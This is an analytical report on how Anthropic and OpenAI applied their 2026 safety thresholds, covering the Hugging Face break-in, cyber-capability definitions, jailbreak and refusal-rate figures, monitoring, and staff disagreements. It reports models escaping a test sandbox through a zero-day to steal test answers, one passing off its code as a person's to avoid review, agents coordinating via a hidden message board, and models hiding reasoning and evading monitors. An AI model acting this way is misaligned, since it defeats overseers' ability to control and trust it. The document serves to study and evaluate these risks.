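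Anthropic said the results were consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace a junior researcher. Zvi, the blogger who later reviewed the August risk report, objected that they were equally consistent with it being able to. The criticism is fair, because a survey result that would be unsurprising whether or not the model could do the job is little evidence either way.

By then the survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, chiefly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching their work, and admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. The decision therefore depended more on one official's judgement than it had in February.

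Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes to give outsiders something to assess. In one, a user asked the model to triple-check a technical tutorial, and it found four more errors, including a function it had invented. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Readers can at least debate whether a competent junior researcher would do such things, though Anthropic chose the examples.

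Anthropic also began to measure how fast its models were improving, by combining many benchmarks into one score. Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers, although the speedup could also have meant that AI was already doubling the pace of progress. It estimated that making individual researchers four times as productive would less than double overall progress, because research needs computing power as well as ideas. The interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could say least about in public. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

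Some staff had claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found the contribution smaller than first thought, or different in kind. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias. Its follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey had the same problem. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

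Later verdicts have relied more on outside testing. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. It reported that METR's tests were consistent with this. Anthropic again listed failures from daily work, including a case in which the model tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also cited METR findings that agreed with its own assessment.

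Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in the February report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions signs that models were accelerating research and development. According to Webull, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in the models.

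## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" cyber thresholds: the same words read differently

Anthropic's employees disagreed over a phrase in a survey question. OpenAI's disputes about cybersecurity in 2026 were over phrases in its published framework, and the public disagreement was between the company and outside organisations rather than between job roles. In February, a watchdog group said OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that the framework required. In July, some of the same critics said OpenAI's models seemed to have crossed the framework's highest threshold, which the company had not acknowledged.

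### The two definitions

OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that make existing kinds of attack much easier to carry out at scale, and "Critical" for abilities that could create a new kind of threat. A model reaches a threshold if it has either of the two abilities listed under it.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out attacks | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Devises and carries out novel attacks on "hardened targets", given only a broad goal |
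| Exploiting software flaws | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human help |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model; guard against misuse before outside release; guard against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

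A *hardened* system has added defences against attack. A *zero-day* exploit is an attack on a previously unknown flaw, so called because the defenders have had no days to fix it. *Misalignment* here means the model itself does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as sabotaging research or escaping from its test environment.

OpenAI doesn't say in the framework where "reasonably hardened" ends and "hardened" begins, or how many systems count as "many". One evaluator might call an up-to-date web browser reasonably hardened, while another might call it hardened. They would then count the same successful attack towards different thresholds, and only the Critical threshold can stop development.

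### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. The company had a test for each skill.

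The new model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. No earlier model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests.

OpenAI says passing all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and respond to an intruder, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. A model also passed a network scenario if it succeeded once in 16 tries, so a pass doesn't show that it can carry out an attack as reliably as a criminal might need.

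A small difference may have decided the result. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, which it measured with CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of that test's challenges three times each, so the gap of three percentage points between the models amounts to about three attempts out of 102. If CVE-Bench was the test the older model failed, the pass mark lay within that gap. The improvement on the network attacks was much clearer.

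Results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, were less clear. On its three sets of shorter challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not treated as High, although Irregular ran the older model with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios.

OpenAI therefore classified the model as High as a precaution, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Altman, the chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. An employee who saw only that post would think the company had found a dangerous ability, when according to the card the tests had left the question open.

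### The missing safeguards

Days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the required misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The accusation had legal consequences because of SB 53, which took effect in January. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

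OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

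OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only by reviewing their activity afterwards. It acknowledged in the card that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. Whether OpenAI had complied therefore depended heavily on whether the requirement applied.

### What the framework's text supports

The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's table lists the safeguards for High cyber capability in one column, which requires misalignment safeguards without any condition. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Zvi and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, though Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project.

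OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule. According to the risk column, a misaligned model with hacking skills is dangerous because it could get around the company's monitoring and other controls, if it can also act by itself for long enough. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment report when a model has High capabilities in any area. This entry would add little in cybersecurity if every model with High cyber capability already needed misalignment safeguards. But it is only weak support for OpenAI's reading, because it would still matter in biology, where OpenAI has no separate requirement of this kind.

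The framework's appendix suggests a compromise that neither side seems to have proposed. It lists several claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. On this reading, the requirement did apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

This would have changed the burden of proof. If OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy, it has to provide the evidence. If the requirement applies only to autonomous models, OpenAI can do without the safeguards until somebody finds that the model is autonomous. The company admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had assumed the worst when it was uncertain about hacking ability, but it didn't do the same for autonomy.

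The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI took the simulated network attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of Irregular's long scenarios, which tested planning and recovery from setbacks. A reasonable evaluator could have concluded that the model probably lacked long-range autonomy, but would have struggled to rule it out with much confidence.

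OpenAI also explained what it meant by the rule in the same document that announced the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, because readers can't easily tell whether an explanation published on launch day is an honest clarification or an exception made for one model. OpenAI promised to make the meaning explicit in a later version of the framework but had not done so by the start of September.

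No public ruling appears to have settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body can decide such questions before a release. In May, OpenAI wrote a separate document for its legal obligations, so a similar dispute today might depend on different wording.

### Had the models that broke into Hugging Face reached Critical?

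In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. The models escaped their locked-down test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its own system had done it (Willison, 2026).

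OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that several outsiders thought the incident met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a "plain reading" of the definition covered the incident because the system had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Calvin agreed and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

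Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face qualified. The phrase has at least two readings. It could mean that a model must be able to exploit even the worst flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system, or that flaws of any severity count. It is also hard to show from one break-in that a model could do the same to "many" systems.

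But these words apply only to the part of the definition about software flaws. A model also reaches Critical if, given a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, and that part has no severity condition. OpenAI's description of the risk gives attacks "involving novel zero-days" as an example of novel operations. The models had used a zero-day, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so they had arguably done more than the definition requires. OpenAI's best reply would be that the test environment or Hugging Face's systems were not "hardened" in the intended sense, but this would be awkward to argue because OpenAI had relied on the test environment to contain the models.

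OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, but it called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not explain there how the break-in fitted that assessment, or discuss the level of the unreleased model.

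The incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had said that misalignment safeguards were necessary once a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and these models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI might answer that the framework requires them for large-scale internal deployment, and that a test is not a deployment. If so, the wording left a serious gap, because a model with its refusals weakened for testing may be more dangerous than the one staff use every day.

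OpenAI later said that the safeguards it used in its products at the time would probably have prevented the break-in. It had not applied those safeguards everywhere. Before the incident, it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the main training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping from test environments.

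### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

While the dispute continued, OpenAI was developing Astra, a different model that was not involved in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
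| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold, and that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

In its August decision, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acted before it was sure. It announced the result the day after reaching it, while its safeguards were still unfinished. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI would delay admitting that a model had a dangerous ability until doing so had no downside.

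The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. An employee who took "halt" literally would have expected all work on Astra to stop. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had not yet found the model to be Critical, or that work under the new rules already had the safeguards the framework demands. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on a reading of "halt" that nobody could have been sure of beforehand. Anthropic did not join the pause and said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*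 (2026).

The pause still delayed work. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that safety research would move first. Monitoring also took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

That post also contains an unusually testable rule. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This settles the burden of proof in advance, so staff don't have to agree on how likely a real breach is before they stop. They could still disagree about what counts as conclusive, but they are expected to pause if they haven't resolved that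 within the 30 minutes.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't do so in time. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, so when Astra arrived there was no published Critical standard to compare it with. The instruction to halt requires only that OpenAI have "specified" such a standard, which the company may have done internally. Its August posts describe many of the new security controls.

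### The evidence that Astra was Critical

By September, OpenAI no longer described the classification as a precaution but said that Astra met the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents quite different evidence from what the company had used in February. OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its hacking puzzles because the models had become too good at them. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. It therefore built another version from more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that one.

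The most direct evidence came from long experiments on widely used software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and developed a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

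The experts made the vague word "hardened" more precise by repeating the browser experiment on the official release. They could have accepted the first result, since the browser already had many defences, but the repeat made it much harder to argue that the target had not really been hardened.

Irregular's pre-release results were more mixed. In its FrontierCyber test, models try to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose most on the easy challenges, from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra, and rose from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, Astra solved, at least once, nine out of ten of the long scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex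 had failed to solve in February.

A strict reader could have argued from these results that Astra was still only High. OpenAI's experiments covered a few products, while the definition says "many", and Irregular's hardest targets had survived. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, and its experts' success against an official browser and an operating system was strong evidence for it.

It is harder to say why OpenAI had not called the July models Critical. OpenAI may accept the narrower reading Johnston described, which requires evidence that a model can exploit the most serious flaws. Astra had provided that evidence by taking over an operating system, and perhaps the July models had not. Or OpenAI may give more weight to planned experiments than to an incident, in which it is hard to know how well the targets were defended. Either standard would be coherent, but OpenAI's posts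 about Astra state neither, so the next evaluator has to guess which reading to apply.

### Was there a pass mark for "sufficient" safeguards?

To release Astra after declaring it Critical, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It announced this conclusion on 1 September. Part of its evidence was that, in tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

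OpenAI did not say what refusal rate a Critical model needed, either in that post or in its safety overview on the day of release. The internal Safeguards Report may contain an efficacy threshold. Without seeing it, outsiders can tell that Astra did better than the earlier model but not whether it did well enough. Astra would have narrowly passed a 90% requirement but failed a 95% one, in which case some other protection had to make up the difference.

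The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably also overstates the improvement. In the system card, OpenAI says it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacking model that it had not used in training. This makes Astra's score more convincing, but it doesn't make the comparison with Sol fairer.

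A refusal rate for single requests can also overstate how safe a model is. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. OpenAI adds other layers of protection for this reason. If a separate filter stopped 90% of the attempts that got past the model, the chance of at least one success in five tries would fall to about 4%. But if the jailbreaks that get past the model usually get past the filter too, the second layer adds much less protection. Whether a reviewer accepts a 91.5% refusal rate could reasonably depend on whether they expect the layers to fail independently.

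OpenAI had published more detail in February about some safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It required the filter that detects conversations about cybersecurity to catch at least 90% of them. A second filter judged whether those conversations were dangerous. It caught 77.8% of risky requests and 88.8% of risky answers in a deliberately difficult test, but OpenAI gave no minimum for this filter.

Outside attackers also beat the February safeguards. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many different requests, and found six complete ones, or about one every 230 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found one in about ten hours, though it sometimes needed many retries. OpenAI decided that its red-teamers' six jailbreaks were not a reason to delay. It argued that universal jailbreaks would be hard to discover,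 that monitoring could catch people who used them, and that the company could fix them quickly. The institute's result makes the first argument look weaker, and a reviewer who relied mainly on that argument might well have voted to wait.

For Astra, OpenAI used a clearer test of how serious a jailbreak was, based on how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how far it reduced the model's abilities. A jailbreak that makes a model incompetent is of little use to an attacker. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them. It was still carrying out a new round of red-teaming when it declared the safeguards sufficient. The final decision was again a judgement, with the Safety Advisory Group recommending release and OpenAI's leaders agreeing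 that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch.

OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first. It also accepted some inconvenience for ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. These limits probably reduced the risk, but OpenAI gave no figure in its announcement for the remaining risk.

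The evidence on misalignment was mixed. OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI partly relies on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When told to hide its actions, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors noticing. In limited testing before the release, the UK institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute did not test whether the model would succeed.

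OpenAI regards the model's good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as a second layer, so it could accept weaker monitoring in a better-behaved model. Someone who trusts behaviour tests less would see the same results as a reason to delay release, because the monitors matter most if those tests are wrong. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra would behave reliably in other settings.

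## Disagreement between companies and among their employees in 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report. According to Axios, the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Both companies had learned in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, but only OpenAI seemed to think it needed to pause work.

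### What each company stopped

The contrast was smaller than it looked, because Anthropic had stopped some work too. It halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its staff began searching old transcripts and saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It also paused some training, which became widely known only after it posted *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. The news site OODA Loop's summary of what Anthropic had paused included some higher-risk *environments*, the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and reward.

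| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got online | Through an unknown software flaw in the company's own test setup | Through a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment |
| Testing | Stopped frontier models from running on research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | Stopped all cyber evaluations |
| Training | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; largest run on hold until 28 August | Pause of several weeks in higher-risk environments for unreleased models |
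| Date it announced the training pause | 18 August | 31 August |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of this work under new safeguards by the start of September, though some risky environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Part of the difference between the companies in mid-August was therefore that OpenAI had told the public about its pause and Anthropic had not.

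OpenAI still appears to have stopped more than Anthropic. This might have happened for practical reasons even if the two companies had identical standards. OpenAI's models had escaped through a security flaw in its own systems, and it had to rebuild parts of its research infrastructure before it could trust them again, while Anthropic's most obvious problem was in a third party's test environment.

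### Which kind of mismatch was it?

The companies' different thresholds explain much of the remaining disagreement. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached Critical in cybersecurity. Since 7 August, OpenAI had been unable to rule out that Astra was at that level. Anthropic's risk report concentrates on misaligned models, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understood the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. An Anthropic model with the same hacking skills as Astra would not have triggered a similar rule, and in February Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause.

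This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the July break-in, before it suspected that Astra was Critical. The companies also seem to have set different burdens of proof. OpenAI said it would keep its largest run on hold while it established "more evidence of alignment". Anthropic was also less sure than before, and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The difference was one of degree, since both companies counted uncertainty against their models and Anthropic kept its riskiest environments closed until somebody had checked them.

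The companies may also have estimated the risk differently, with good reason. Anthropic's low rating depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Its evidence is that the models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised action. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. OpenAI had less reason to be confident in its oversight. Its staff disclosed on 5 August that its agents had worked together for months before the break-in, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees didn't know about.

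thezvi thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now, but he is sceptical of the evidence for it, because a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice its own models' intrusions until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is a good objection to relying on monitoring, but it is weaker evidence that the models were hiding anything, since nobody needs to conceal actions that nobody is checking.

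Risk tolerance is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. Anthropic argued that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test, and its list of benefits included the example it sets, the safety information it publishes and its support for regulation. OpenAI made no comparable calculation in its August statement. Neither company gave a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and readers can't infer one from "low" or "very low" because the terms have no strict definitions. Two people could both endorse Anthropic's rating but disagree about whether to continue development if "low" means one in a thousand to one of them and one in fifty to the other.

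Outsiders also couldn't compare the models themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but nobody has published a comparison of its hacking skills with Astra's. Outsiders can't separate safety reasons from commercial ones either. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made delay expensive. But several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the company would have lost even more researchers without a pause.

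Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, with no fixed length of delay. By that standard, the length of a pause is a poor measure of a company's caution unless one also knows what the company had to fix and how high it set the bar.

### The July letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signers on the first day, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A copy of that day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 867 signed by name and 267 anonymously,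 and that 70 left public comments. Willison recorded 1,324 signers by early August.

The share of staff who agreed with the letter can't be calculated from the number of signers, because that number leaves out people who saw the letter and decided not to sign. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter also isn't evidence of a split between employees and their bosses.

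The signers agreed on a mild remedy. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. He also thinks the letter shows that many employees are "terrified" of what may happen, but a signature can't establish that. The wording, which Fortune (2026) called "notably careful and slightly vague", made it easier for people with different views to sign. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 30% could both want a way to slow down later.

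The letter helps explain why someone might think the danger is too high and still oppose a pause by their own employer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose an employee puts the yearly chance of disaster at 5% if every company carries on, 4.9% if only their own company pauses, and 3% if all of them pause. They might well refuse to give up their company's lead to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but gladly give it up to lower the risk by two points. A colleague with the same tolerance for risk who expected other companies to follow a good example would vote to pause at once, so the two would be disagreeing about how competitors behave.

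### Three Anthropic researchers in September

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible.

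If he is right, OpenAI's staff underestimate the risk, while Anthropic's staff largely share his estimate but disagree with him about what to do. He has worked at both companies, so he is unusually well placed to compare them. But he is one person describing the beliefs of hundreds or thousands of colleagues, and he resigned over this issue.

Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic confirmed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

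Hubinger's figure is an estimate of the total danger, which alone doesn't settle whether to resign, because that decision depends on how much difference the company makes. Two researchers could both put the chance of catastrophe at 12%, have the same tolerance for risk, and still decide differently. One might stay because she thinks the chance would be 14% without Anthropic, since less careful companies would lead the field. The other might leave because he thinks Anthropic makes everyone race faster, and that without it the chance would be 10%.

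Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is the most direct public statement about how views vary with seniority, but it is one team leader's impression, and Nolan reported no figures to support it. If the pattern is real, one explanation could be that senior people see more evidence, such as results from unreleased models. Another could be that the most worried people joined the field early and so became senior. Only the first explanation would give junior staff a reason to raise their own estimates of the risk.

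People who worry more about risk are not always more cautious. A senior manager may be more worried than a junior engineer and still accept the risk in order to stay ahead of a rival.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

By November the argument had moved to whether some models should ever be released. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources were more than two dozen unnamed people, inside and outside the companies, who were familiar with the debates. They said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it.

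These two dozen people were not a random sample. Worried staff have more reason to speak to a reporter than contented staff, and "many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. But two dozen is too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled individuals, and the report is stronger evidence than hearsay from outside the companies. As an example of such hearsay, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* had quoted the chief executive of Every, another technology company, in August on the "real concern" among researchers at the AI companies.

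Mills's sources broadly agreed that researchers don't yet know how to control the most advanced models. They disagreed about whether anyone can fix this soon and what to do about it. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

Limiting a model to internal use is a compromise that would reassure people who mainly fear criminal misuse, because criminals could not simply open an account. But the model would still be writing code and doing research inside the company, so the compromise would not reassure people who mainly fear the model itself. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two employees could therefore agree that a model is "too unsafe to release" and disagree about whether the company should use it internally.

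Anthropic took the second concern seriously in its reply. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The company said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company denied that staff have such doubts. Six days later, news broke that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, though nothing public shows that pressure from staff was the reason.

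Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The first complaint is about executives' estimates of the risk and the second about their tolerance for it. The first also seems to contradict Marks, who thought concern rose with seniority. Marks and the employees could both be right if senior researchers are the most worried people in a company and the executives above them are less worried, or if the sources were describing different companies. Employees who see an executive approve a release may also assume that the executive doesn't understand the danger, when the executive understands it and accepts it.

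According to Nolan, leaders at both companies have justified continuing by arguing that safety and capability need not conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They also hope that such models will help make later ones safe. Pachocki made that argument in September but also called a race towards self-improving AI risky, and supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Executives who hold these views could see building more capable models as partly a way to improve safety, and employees who expect those models to deceive their testers would disagree.

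### Do engineers, evaluators and managers hold different standards?

Nobody appears to have published a study in which engineers, evaluators, policy staff and managers at AI companies answered the same question about acceptable risk, so the idea that these roles hold different standards is only partly tested.

Surveys of AI experts mostly don't ask how much risk they would accept. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts instead asked machine learning researchers how likely disaster was. As Nolan reports, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. These estimates come from one broad profession and don't show how its members compare with the people who manage releases. The estimate also doubled when the question specified loss of control, although disaster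 from one cause can't be more likely than disaster from any cause. A comparison between job roles would have to use identical wording, or differences in the answers might come from the questions rather than the roles.

Anthropic's two staff surveys on automating research were closer to a real release decision, but they covered what a model could do, and the company didn't publish the answers by job. The surveys were also far too small to compare engineers with evaluators. If, for example, 20% of engineers and 40% of evaluators would hold back a certain model, a survey would need about 80 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Anthropic surveyed 16 people in total the first time and 18 the second.

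People's positions are visible in only a few cases. One is the Model Behavior team's unease before the GPT-4o update. Another is the gap between staff and executives that employees described to Mills, though that account comes only from the staff's side. Both cases suggest that people closer to a model's behaviour can be more worried than those who decide whether to release it, but neither shows that engineers differ from evaluators, or that either group differs from policy staff.

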